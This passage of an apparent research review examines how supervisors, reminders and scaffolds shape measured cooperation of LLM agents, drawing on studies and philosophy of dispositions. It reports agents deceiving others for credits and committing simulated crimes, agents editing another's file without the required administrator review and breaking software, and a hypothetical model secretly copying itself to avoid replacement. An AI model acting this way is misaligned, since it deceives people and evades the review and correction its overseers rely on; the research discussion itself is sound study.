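In another of their experiments, a detective game where agents pool clues, Qwen-2.5-72B succeeded 59.8% of the time without resets and 70.1% with the best monitor and a single reset. With the worst monitor they had trained, it succeeded 62.0% of the time, even though the games lasted about as long. Extra attempts helped much less when the monitor was bad at picking which games to restart.

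Some restarts probably corrected real mistakes. The researchers read 50 interventions by the monitor in the detective game and found an identifiable problem in 76% of them, most often false information an agent had shared. Restarting after such a mistake may give a fairer picture of what the agents would do when they understand the situation. But in a social dilemma, an agent may also be uncertain because it is tempted to overfish. A monitor that detects only uncertainty can't distinguish temptation from confusion, and restarting after both would remove some of the behavior a cooperation study is meant to measure.

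### Proposed and executed cooperation

The problem is clearest when a supervisor can overrule moves. Suppose agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma make 100 decisions, proposing to cooperate in 60 and defect in 40. The supervisor reverses 30 of the defections before the other player sees them, so the log of final moves contains 90 cooperative decisions.

The proposed cooperation rate is 60% and the executed rate is 90%. If the supervisor never reverses a cooperative move, the two are related like this:

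executed rate = p + r × (1 − p)

Here p is the proposed rate and r is the share of defections that the supervisor reverses, which is 0.75 in this example. With the same supervisor, a model that proposes cooperation only 20% of the time would have an executed rate of 80%. The two models' proposed rates differ by 40 points, but the executed rates in the log differ by only 10.

A researcher who has only the final moves cannot recover p without knowing r. Even without a supervisor, a group's total cooperation can reveal little about how its individual members behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in a repeated social dilemma on a network. The agents could reproduce how cooperation developed in human groups without reproducing how individuals behaved or adapted to their neighbors.

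For recorded proposals to measure the agent's own cooperation, the supervisor must also act after the agent has chosen. If the supervisor adds a hint beforehand, as SupervisorAgent can, the proposal already reflects the supervisor's influence. The monitor that Leins and colleagues used to write corrections for a drifting character also intervened beforehand.

### Why even the 60% may be too high

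In the example, each agent sees a history in which its partner cooperated 90% of the time, but the supervisor created a third of those cooperative moves. An agent that reciprocates cooperation will therefore propose it more often than it would without the supervisor.

Suppose both agents follow the same simple rule. Each proposes cooperation with probability 0.65 if its partner's last executed move was cooperative, and 0.15 if it was a defection. Over a long run:

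proposed rate = 0.15 + 0.50 × (partner's executed rate)

With the supervisor, the partner's executed rate is 90%, so the proposed rate is 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 60%, as in the example. Without the supervisor, proposed and executed moves are the same, so the cooperation rate p satisfies p = 0.15 + 0.50p, which gives 30%. The agents would therefore cooperate half as often without the supervisor as they propose to with it.

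The supervisor's total effect is then to raise cooperation by 60 points, from 30% to 90%. Half of this comes from the moves it reversed and half from the agents' responses to the altered history. Subtracting the reversals from the log removes only the first half.

Real agents respond to such histories. Tewolde and colleagues report that, in games with changing partners, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against players who had defected in the previous round. A supervisor that hid those defections would probably have prevented some of the retaliation. Liu and colleagues raised cooperation in most of their models by replacing real rounds with invented cooperative ones. A supervisor that overrules agents changes the record in a similar way.

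The 60% could also be too low. An agent may learn that defection carries no penalty if its partner keeps cooperating regardless. If the agent knows that the supervisor will reverse most of its defections, it may also put less thought into its proposals. Which effect is larger would depend on the model and on whether its history lists its own proposals or only the executed moves.

Agents can also hand over their decisions voluntarily. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' mechanisms, agents can delegate to a mediator, which chooses their moves according to a public plan that depends on how many agents have delegated. The agents propose and vote on these plans. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, the average payoff was 0.07 without the mediator and 0.70 with it.

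The mediator makes the cooperative moves here, but the agents choose to let it, so they share credit for the cooperation. However, the individual moves should not be counted as independent acts of generosity. Most of the agents' written reasoning cited their own payoff or the best strategic response, so delegation mainly shows that they recognized a useful arrangement.

### Cooperation through manipulation

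A supervisor can raise cooperation by persuading agents, without overruling them. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated a network of 80 agents that received a new persuasive campaign every 10 steps. With no restrictions on the campaigns, 87.3% of agents cooperated toward the end of the run. When rules excluded fear-based, misleading or very intense campaigns, and a further step favored gentler ones, the rate was 77.0%.

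The 80 agents are not language models, however. Each cooperates with a probability given by a formula:

P(cooperate) = σ(−0.25 + 2.1p + 0.85es)

In this formula, p is the agent's prosocial disposition, e is its accumulated exposure to campaigns, s is its susceptibility, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More exposure therefore raises cooperation by assumption. The only language model in the simulation is Llama-3.3-70B, which proposes campaigns.

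The main ethical harm, lost autonomy, is also built into the design. De Curtò and de Zarzà define autonomy as 1 minus 0.18 times the average effective exposure (e × s), so it must fall as exposure rises. They report autonomy of 0.867 without restrictions and 0.985 with them. They then multiply cooperation by autonomy, integrity and fairness, and the restricted system scores higher on this combined measure, at 0.741 compared with 0.645.

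The unconstrained language model's own proposals consistently used moral themes and factual claims. The researchers added the fear-based alternatives as a stress test, and a separate rule that selected for the largest increase in cooperation picked them. The researchers' statement that the model readily chooses fear-based campaigns is therefore misleading.

The study therefore provides little evidence about how language-model agents respond to manipulation, but it does show why separating proposals from executed moves is not always enough. All 80 agents make their own final choices, so the cooperation rates for proposals and executed moves are identical, even though the supervisor produced some of the cooperation.

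### When oversight reduces cooperation

In some systems, a supervisor reduces cooperation between agents, and this may be what its designers want. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave two agents separate programming tasks in a shared code repository. One agent needed a change to a file that the other owned. It was supposed to ask an administrator, a scripted reviewer that approved only harmless changes, but the administrator stopped responding after two warm-up tasks. The owner could still edit the file, and the researchers counted an edit as a favor when it helped the other agent without review.

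They tested several restrictions on pairs of agents running GPT-6-Luna. The agents had no shared reward, and their instructions did not ask them to help each other:

| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Tasks the requesting agent completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 86% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the administrator | 61% | 61% |
| Make only changes your own task needs | 0% | 0% |
| No shared message channel | 20% | 20% |

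Telling agents to send requests only to the administrator stopped them from asking each other directly, and favors fell by 25 points. The remaining favors were all voluntary and came from owners who saw requests to the administrator in the shared channel and made the changes themselves. Researchers who counted only direct requests would have concluded that cooperation had disappeared.

In a smaller comparison, the administrator either stopped responding after the warm-up or stayed available throughout. When it stayed available, favors fell from 54% of tasks to zero, and the requesting agents' success rose from 54% to 93%. The requesting agents no longer needed favors because they could get their changes approved in the normal way, so the drop does not mean that agents had become less willing to help.

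Whether the agents help also depends on what else they have to do. When the researchers cut the owner's limit from 15 turns to 4, the owner stopped doing favors. When they kept the 4-turn limit but told the owner to help after finishing its own work, it did favors in 87% of tasks. The owner had enough turns to help but mostly did so only when told to.

More cooperation was not always better. In tasks where the obvious change would break another team's software, about 44% of GPT-6-Luna's favors broke it when there was no added rule, and almost the same share did when requests had to go through the administrator. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused this kind of damage in less than 2% of its favors in the main experiment, so a model that does fewer favors may also do them more carefully.

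### A manager with the same weaknesses

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. In the first phase, it gave away items and offered discounts too easily. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The manager rejected more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity moved to other forms. Counting only discounts would have made the manager look much stricter than it was.

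The manager was meant to prevent drift, but Anthropic notes that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which is unsurprising because both ran on the same model. Neither agent objected when an employee suggested a contract for future onions that US law prohibits. The two also sometimes chatted through the night and drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence", until more forceful prompts helped stop this.

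Besides introducing the manager, Anthropic upgraded the model, rewrote the instructions and added tools, so the shop's better results can't be credited to the manager. Anthropic suspects the manager may have been a hindrance, and found it more useful to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers.

Reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom later tested the setups from both phases, the first without the manager and the second with it. According to an account in To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days. The reporters also staged a boardroom coup against the manager.

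The same problem could arise in social dilemmas, although cooperating in one is different from being generous to customers. If a model is too easily persuaded to cooperate, a second copy acting as its supervisor may approve the same bad deals. The executed cooperation rate would then stay close to the proposed rate, and a researcher might mistake the lack of reversals for independent confirmation that the agent had chosen well. A supervisor running on a different model might catch more of these mistakes, but its own tendencies would also affect the measured cooperation rate.

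## How much do reported cooperation rates and model rankings depend on the setup?

Cooperation rates can depend heavily on easily overlooked details of the setup. In one Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, rewriting an agent's character description as a bullet list cut GPT-5.2's cooperation rate from 98% to 23%. Other changes hardly mattered, and the same change could have a large effect on one model and almost none on another. Stabilizers repeat, rewrite and rearrange the text an agent sees, so they can introduce changes like these during a run. A ranking of models by how much they cooperate may hold only for the scaffold used to measure it.

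### One character in three formats

Ye and colleagues published this experiment twice in 2026, in May as *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* and in October with revised figures. Two copies of a model played 10 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, and the researchers ran each condition 30 times. Both copies had the same character, a strategic player who wants to maximize its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this description as prose, as a bullet list and as a two-column table. These are the October figures for the change in cooperation rate, in percentage points:

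| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

The May version put GPT-5.2's largest gap at 76 points, so the main result barely changed. For DeepSeek, it reported a gap of about 1 point between prose and bullets and described this as essentially no effect. The table format, which that comparison leaves out, lowered DeepSeek's cooperation by 7.7 points, a small but statistically significant drop.

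All four models cooperated most with the prose description. GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the prose, while Gemini cooperated about as much with the table as with the bullets. A general rule such as "structured text makes agents defect" would describe Gemini but not GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 averaged 23%, but its rate probably varied widely between runs. The 95% confidence interval for its 75-point drop is 62 to 88 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points across the 30 pairs of runs. Since nearly all the agents with the prose description cooperated, most of this variation must come from the runs with bullets. Agents probably cooperated for much of the game in some of those runs and hardly at all in others.

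### Do the three texts say the same thing?

The bullet list and the table contain the same four phrases, word for word, and the table adds only a header and labels such as "Goal" and "Style". GPT-5.2's 74-point gap between the two formats must therefore come from the layout and the labels.

The prose version differs a little more from the bullets. It begins "You are a strategic participant", while the bullets appear under the heading "Persona profile" without stating whose profile it is. The prose also mentions competitiveness only as a side condition, telling the agent to seek an advantage "while staying competitive". The bullets make it a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive", as prominent as maximizing payoff. An agent could take that as an order to beat the other player, and the only way to outscore someone in a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect while they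 cooperate.

The table puts the same phrase under "Style" and labels the payoff "Goal". This may be why GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more with the table than with the bullets, though it doesn't explain Gemini's results. Most people would probably consider the three texts interchangeable, so a researcher could reasonably have used any of them. But the prose and the bullets differ slightly in meaning as well as format, so the 75-point drop is not purely an effect of formatting.

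Summaries often turn prose into lists with headings. If a scaffold did this to an agent's character description, the agent's cooperation rate might change even if the summary left nothing out. No published experiment appears to have changed the format partway through a run.

### A different opponent reverses the order

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One used tit-for-tat, one chose at random, one always cooperated and one always defected. Against the program that always cooperates, an agent earns 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, so its payoff shows how often it cooperated:

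average payoff = 5 − 2 × cooperation rate

According to the May version, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. That is the largest possible gap, so the agent must have cooperated every time with the prose and never with the table. It earned 1.46 points less with the bullets than with the table, which gives a cooperation rate of 73%. The order is very different when GPT-5.2 plays a copy of itself:

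| Description | Cooperation with a program that always cooperates | Cooperation with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100% | 98% |
| Bullets | 73% | 23% |
| Table | 0% | 97% |

With the table, GPT-5.2 looks highly exploitative in one test and almost perfectly cooperative in the other. The opponents' moves can't fully explain this, because the agent defected against the program even in the first round, before it had seen any moves. The prompts also described the opponents differently, one as following a fixed, unknown policy and the other as a model with the same kind of prompt. An agent has more reason to cooperate if it expects its opponent to reason as it does.

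The effect of format also depended on the opponent. For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to bullets changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against the four programs and by 75 points against a copy. For Gemini, the same switch changed cooperation by 7 points against the programs and by 36 against a copy.

Reciprocity may explain this increase. In the earlier example of two agents without a supervisor, each cooperated at a rate of 15% plus half its partner's rate, which came to 30%. If the 15% fell to 5% for one agent and its partner's rate stayed at 30%, that agent's rate would drop by 10 points. If it fell to 5% for both agents, both rates would drop by 20 points, to 10%. Reciprocity could similarly magnify the effect of a stabilizer that makes each agent slightly less willing to cooperate.

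But playing a copy can also hide an effect. Switching from prose to the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 59 points against the programs and by only 1 point against a copy. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the change was 43 points against the programs and 14 against a copy. A study in which models play only copies of themselves could therefore miss a large effect on cooperation with other partners.

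### Effects that stayed small

Most of the other changes Ye and colleagues tried had much smaller effects. In one test, they kept the prose description but reworded the rules of the game. A moralized version offered a choice between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person. It raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5's by less than 1 and DeepSeek's by 2. Gemini's fell by 9 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

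Another version called cooperation the safer choice and defection the riskier one. This is misleading, because a cooperator can end up with nothing while a defector always gets at least 1 point. Cooperation still changed by less than 8 percentage points in every model, so even incorrect wording doesn't always have a large effect on agents.

The format of the history also mattered little (see the section on summaries). But the researchers tested it only with the prose description, so it might matter more to an agent whose character makes it more willing to defect.

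GPT-5.2's cooperation rate also differed by at least 17 points between two of their experiments, a difference they did not set out to test. It cooperated 98.2% of the time when given a prose description in the experiment on formats. In the experiment that compared neutral and moralized rules, it cooperated at most 80.7% of the time under the neutral rules, since the moralized version raised its rate by 19.3 points and the rate can't exceed 100%. Both experiments described the rules in prose, but the published prompts word them differently, which probably explains the gap.

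Small effects can also be harder to reproduce. In a second simulation by the same team, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network, and the researchers measured how often agents interacted with others who shared their views. In the May version, showing each agent up to 10 posts instead of 5 had a significant effect with GPT-5.2, but making the agents more active did not. In the October version, only making the agents more active had a significant effect.

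The October version also compared history windows of two and four rounds in this simulation. With the longer window, the share of interactions between agents with the same views rose by about 4 to 6 points in three models, but it didn't change significantly in GPT-5.2. A researcher who tested only GPT-5.2 might have concluded that window length didn't matter.

### Five worlds with the same scaffold

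Ten rounds leave little time for drift. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents who could talk, trade, vote on laws and commit crimes such as theft and arson. Every agent in four of the towns ran on the same model, and the fifth town had a mixture. The outcomes were very different:

| World | Survivors out of 10 | Governance | Violence |
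|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | Strong | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate | Extreme |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Low | Extreme |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | None | Low |
| Mixed | 3 | Fragile | Medium |

The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents also all died. They committed few crimes, but they never coordinated or voted, so a low crime count doesn't by itself show that agents cooperated.

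The Claude agents committed no crimes and voted 332 times, but 98% of their votes were in favor. On the researchers' scale, an approval rate above 85% suggests that voters are just approving whatever comes up. The Claude world also had the most cases of confirmed deception. In 18 cases, agents asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none. The Grok world had 4 such cases, but it lasted about four days, so both worlds had roughly one a day.

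All five worlds used the same scaffold, which included several stabilizers:

- The agents saw the rules in three places: in a constitution mentioned in the system prompt, in notes within the system prompt itself, and in the descriptions of individual tools. They read the tool descriptions when choosing what to do, so this is re-injection at the moment of decision.
- The system prompt gave each agent a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator.
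- The agents wrote diaries summarizing their experiences and could read them later. This resembles compaction, although the scaffold also kept a searchable log of events.
- Relationship records stored labels and a history for every other agent, including how far to trust it.
- The software blocked some actions unless the agent met certain conditions. For example, it could vote only at the town hall.

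The scaffold could also make conflict worse. About 40 of the tools, including ones for hugging, punching and intimidating others, appeared only when they seemed relevant to the agent's recent reasoning, so an agent already thinking about a fight could find a tool for starting one.

### What a constant scaffold can show

The four single-model worlds had the same rules, tools and starting conditions, so these can't explain why the worlds turned out differently. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report that the broad outcome was consistent. This is good evidence that changing the model changes what happens in this scaffold.

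It doesn't show how the models would compare without the stabilizers. For two models A and B:

C(A, e, s) − C(B, e, s) = [C(A, e, none) − C(B, e, none)] + [stabilizer effect on A − stabilizer effect on B]

Suppose model A cooperates 90% of the time with a scaffold that repeats the rules, and model B 50%. Without the scaffold, A may still be 40 points more cooperative than B. Or it may be only 10 points more cooperative, and gain 30 points more than B from seeing the rules repeated. We can't tell which is true if every run includes the repeated rules.

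The stabilizers also used the same software but held different content, because the agents wrote their own diaries and chose their own labels for one another. After a few days, agents in a hostile world would be reading hostile records, which makes it hard to separate a model's first reactions from the effects of its own records of them.

Akkil and colleagues are inconsistent about where the behavior comes from. When they define their crime measure, they write that a high crime count under identical rules shows that the tendency toward coercion comes from the model, not the environment. Elsewhere, they argue that safety research should analyze the whole system, including the population of agents, the environment and the feedback between them.

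Their results fit the second view better. This table shows the share of each model's actions that were crimes:

| Model | Own world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Grok's rate was about ten times lower in the mixed world. The researchers suggest that better-behaved neighbors restrained it, but that world had only three Grok agents, and the all-Grok world collapsed too quickly for a fair comparison. They also interpret Claude's increase as a sign that agents pick up bad norms from others, but that interpretation rests on three crimes by a single agent out of more than 8,000 actions, too few to show a trend.

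The choice of model still mattered a lot, but it would not have been enough to predict which agents committed most of the crimes. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 crimes, with crime rates of 7.8% and 3.1%. A third Gemini agent in the same world committed only three, a rate of 0.6%.

The honesty ranking reversed in the mixed world. Claude's own world had at least 18 confirmed deceptions and Gemini's had 5. In the mixed world, Gemini agents accounted for 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptions and the two Claude agents for none, although at the rate seen in Claude's own world those two would have produced three or four. These numbers are small, and the published figures come from one representative run per world. Akkil and colleagues warn against using them to rank models.

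### Do scaffolds change other scores as much?

Outside cooperation research, there is good evidence that some scaffolds make little difference on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unnecessary refusals. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. The first let the model reason and use simple tools, the second added a critic that reviewed its answer, and the third split each question into parts for separate workers.

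Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time. The rate was 75.1% with tools and 75.0% with the critic, both within the 2-point difference that Gringras had decided in advance was too small to matter. Splitting the question lowered the rate to 68.6%.

Most of that drop may come from the question format. The safety questions were mostly multiple choice, and splitting them usually removed the answer options before the workers saw them. In a separate test, Gringras gave five models matched questions with and without answer options. Removing the options changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most question sets, although the two formats also had to be scored differently.

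A scaffold that gave each worker the full question had almost no overall effect when the format stayed the same. When the questions included answer options, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. When the questions had no options, the models gave 837 good answers with the scaffold and 843 without it.

These small averages deserve as much weight as Ye and colleagues' 75-point drop because they come from far more data and a preregistered plan. They suggest that adding a scaffold doesn't necessarily change behavior much when the model still sees the same question. But the tests were mild in some ways. The first scaffold called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of cases, so most answers still came from a single call.

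The critic, the closest match to a supervisor agent, had a small overall effect but larger effects on some individual measures. It raised truthfulness by 4.1 points and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1. It hardly changed the scores for unnecessary refusals, so it must have lowered the scores on the bias questions.

Opposite effects on different models can also cancel out in an average. On sycophancy, splitting the questions changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Gringras calculates that the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This is a weak reason to ignore scaffolds, because some benchmarks are much harder than others.

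Even small effects can reorder models that start close together. This table shows the overall safety scores of the five models that have results on all four benchmarks, calculated from the changes Gringras reports:

| Model | Direct | Tools | Critic | Split questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
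| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

Opus had a large enough lead to come first every time. Llama 4 was last when the models answered directly, but it tied for second under the critic scaffold and was second under the scaffold that split the questions. Gaps of a point or two could be due to chance, so the order of the middle models means little under any scaffold.

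Some scaffolds have larger effects than these. Gringras cites work by Yin and colleagues on 750 tasks for embodied agents, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

The small effects may also not carry over to repeated games. Each of Gringras's questions stands alone, so a slightly different answer to one doesn't affect the next. In a long social dilemma, one extra defection can provoke others. A scaffold that changes results on separate questions by 2 points could therefore change a cooperation rate by much more, or not at all if the agents readily forgive each other.

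## Does a stabilized agent show the model's own disposition?

An agent can have a disposition without showing it, so adding a stabilizer could move the measured cooperation rate closer to the model's own tendency or further from it. There are four main views about what a stabilized agent shows. The interference view is that stabilizers remove confusion and reveal how the model tends to behave. The substitution view is that stabilizers produce the behavior themselves. The setup view is that a model has no disposition apart from some setup. The deployment view is that researchers should ask about the system people will use, not the model alone. Philosophers have long debated similar problems using examples of glasses, wires and poisons, which help show where these views conflict. These examples also suggest that the answer depends on the stabilizer, since a neutral reminder of the rules more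 plausibly reveals a disposition than a vector that pushes the model toward altruism does.

### Finks, masks, mimics and antidotes

The most obvious definition of a disposition, which philosophers call the simple conditional analysis, fails in several ways. Under this definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a model is cooperative if it would cooperate when given the chance.

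The philosopher C. B. Martin published one counterexample in 1994, which Alexander Bird retells in *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004). A wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct a current when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that cuts the power whenever a conductor touches the wire, so the wire never conducts even though it is live until then. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment of contact, so that the dead wire passes the test for a live one.

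David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) tells a similar story about a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. A disposition that would vanish when tested is "finkish". Lewis repairs the definition by basing the disposition on an internal property of the object. The glass is fragile because it has some internal property that, together with the blow, would break it if the glass kept that property for long enough.

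A mask keeps a disposition from showing without changing the internal property behind it. Mark Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, describes a fragile cup with packing inside that stops it from deforming, so it would survive a blow even though it is still fragile. A mimic makes an object behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. Johnston's gold chalice is not fragile, but an angel has decided to shatter it if someone drops it.

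Bird introduced the term "antidote" in 1998 for much the same thing as a mask. An antidote may save a person who has swallowed poison, but the poison is still just as poisonous. Bird also describes an irritable man who wants to avoid getting angry. If he takes a fast-acting calming drug at the first provocation, the drug is a fink because it changes the state that made him irritable. Biting his tongue is more like an antidote, since he stays irritable but doesn't show it.

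A model's weights, the numbers set by its training, normally stay the same throughout a run. If its disposition to cooperate depends only on the weights, drift can mask that disposition but not remove it. But if the disposition belongs to the whole agent, including its history, drift could remove it, because the history changes every round. A supervisor that reverses a defection masks the agent's tendency to defect and makes the agent appear cooperative.

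### The interference view

Experimenters often repeat the rules to human subjects and check that they understand them. If a subject misreads the payoff table and chooses the wrong move, that choice is weak evidence of how generous they are. Similarly, an agent that has lost track of the game may defect by mistake, and a reminder lets it act on its actual tendencies.

Lewis's account of dispositions supports this view. He argues that two objects with the same internal properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. The sorcerer's glass is therefore as fragile as an identical glass without a sorcerer. Two copies of a model have identical weights, so on this account they also have the same dispositions. If one copy cooperates 60% of the time and another cooperates 85% of the time after reminders, the difference must come from outside the weights. On the interference view,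 the 85% is the better guide to the model's disposition because the reminders kept the rules clearly in view.

The main objection is that the interference may come from the model itself. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2008) imagine Saul, who is adding 187 and 23 in a quiet room with plenty of paper and coffee. He forgets to carry a digit, and nothing outside him causes the mistake. They also compare two men who can drink milk without discomfort. Joon is lactose intolerant but adds the enzyme lactase to his drink, while Jim's body makes its own. The added enzyme masks Joon's intolerance, but nobody would say that Jim has an intolerance that his body masks.

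They conclude that an object lacks a disposition if something inside it would always block that disposition. Drift may be an internal block of this kind. Experiments by Arike and colleagues suggest, though not conclusively, that agents drift partly by imitating their own past actions, a tendency that comes from the model. If a model stops cooperating whenever its history gets long, perhaps it isn't disposed to cooperate in long games.

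A defender can reply that only the model's tendency to imitate is in its weights, while the record it imitates is outside them. Handfield and Bird's principle is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) entry lists seven philosophers who have criticized the idea that dispositions can't have internal finks, including Bird himself in an unpublished manuscript. But the most useful reply is to narrow the claim. The model may be disposed to cooperate while the rules are fresh, even if it isn't disposed to do so after 500 rounds without help. A reminder can reveal this narrower disposition, as long as the researcher reports that condition.

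The interference view also needs a way to identify interference without looking at the cooperation rate. Martin saw a similar problem with adding "other things being equal" to the definition of a live wire, as Markus Schrenk explains in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (2010). Nobody can list everything that might interfere, and a general exception for anything that stops the wire from being live makes the definition circular. Similarly, if researchers count every defection as interference, every model is "cooperative unless something interferes." If an agent misstates the payoffs before it defects, researchers have evidence of confusion that doesn't depend on the cooperation rate.

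### The substitution view

Lewis also describes Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who picks on Willie will suffer for it, but Lewis says the disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother. On the substitution view, a supervisor that reverses an agent's defections is like the brother. The agent's partner gets cooperation, but a researcher who attributes it to the agent is describing an engineered stand-in for the model.

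The same worry applies to some reminders. For example, the warning in GovSim about how much fish the agents could safely catch contained part of the answer the researchers were looking for.

But text affects behavior only through the model. Johnston's angel could shatter a chalice of any material, whereas the GovSim warning helped GPT-4o-mini and did nothing for Llama-2-7B. GPT-4o-mini must have contributed something that Llama-2-7B did not, so the improvement doesn't seem to be due to the warning alone.

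Someone who holds the substitution view can accept this and still object to the label. GPT-4o-mini showed a disposition to fish sustainably when told the limit, which is different from a disposition to work out the limit and respect it without help. Similarly, a person who donates whenever someone asks may never donate otherwise. A study that reports only "this model sustains shared resources" doesn't distinguish between the two dispositions.

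Part of the disagreement is over whether it matters how the cooperation comes about. Lewis contrasts two cases. In one, a man who hates styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. A struck dish would end up broken, but calling it fragile would be misleading at best, because fragile things normally break more directly. In the other, HIV kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defenses against other infections, but people still call it a lethal virus.

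"Cooperative" could be used like either word. Someone who only wants the fish to survive may not care whether the model or the warning was responsible, but someone who wants to predict how the model will treat a new partner in another scaffold should care a great deal.

### A rule reminder and an altruism vector

Suppose one scaffold repeats the payoff table every 50 rounds, without advising the model what to do, while another adds an altruism vector to the model's activations throughout the run. Both raise the cooperation rate from 60% to 85%. The reminder may have removed something that was hiding the model's own disposition to cooperate, but the vector has probably produced behavior that only resembles that disposition.

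Johnston defines a mimic as having a cause outside both the object and the circumstances of the test. The payoff table is part of the game, and the agent saw it before the first round, so repeating it adds little new to the test. A neutral reminder should also help an agent act on whatever tendency it has, so a cooperative agent could cooperate more consistently and a selfish agent could defect more consistently.

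The altruism vector is an intervention from outside the game, meant to push the model in one direction. Sun and Zhang's vector made a model more generous even in single decisions, where there was no drift to remove. Such a vector resembles a calming drug that Bird's irritable man takes every morning. Any calm he shows on the drug is poor evidence of his temperament without it.

However, a vector can also undo drift. Suppose the projection of the model's activations on the altruism direction is 4 at the start of a run and falls to 2 by round 300. A constant vector that adds 2 restores the original value in round 300, but it is too strong in round 1, where it raises the value to 6. An activation cap that acts only when the projection is below 4 would avoid this in principle.

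Besides restoring what the agent knew, a reminder can also add new material, such as an argument for cooperation that the original rules did not contain. Researchers therefore need to check what a stabilizer adds as well as its type.

A stabilizer can also become part of the model. An engineer could save the altruism vector in the model's file, so that the model always adds it at the same layer. Handfield and Bird consider a similar change to Lewis's glass example, in which the sorcerer builds the protective spell into the glass itself. They think this glass is no longer fragile. By the same reasoning, the edited file is a new model that is itself disposed to be altruistic, although it behaves exactly like the old model with the vector added from outside.

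### Would asking the model settle it?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argued in March 2026, in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, that a model's answers about imaginary situations are a poor guide to how agents behave. This is a problem for researchers who want to avoid the effects of stabilization by asking the model, without a scaffold, what it would do in round 300. Many safety tests use the same method, describing a situation in a few sentences and asking the model to choose a response. Applying the results to agents requires assuming that the model would respond the same way in a scaffold. The paper identifies four differences between the two settings that make this doubtful.

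A model gets different inputs when it answers a questionnaire than when it acts as an agent. In the paper's example, the model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow, and is asked whether it will secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and would have to work out that the upgrade was its replacement. Similarly, an agent in a long game may see a list of moves and have to judge whether its partner is trustworthy.

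The outputs differ because a questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers, while an agent can combine many small actions that each look harmless. This difference matters less in a plain Prisoner's Dilemma, where the questionnaire and the game offer the same two choices.

Agents also interact with their surroundings continually. A questionnaire answer usually has no consequences, but an agent's defection can provoke its partner, and the agent then reads the partner's reply. This is probably the most important of the four differences for repeated games.

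Finally, the model processes information differently inside a scaffold, which can prompt it to plan, reason and use stored memories. Reminders and summaries contribute to this difference, so a questionnaire given without them can't measure their effects.

Some of the paper's evidence concerns what models can do rather than what they tend to do. For example, one scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. The evidence on behavior is more relevant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

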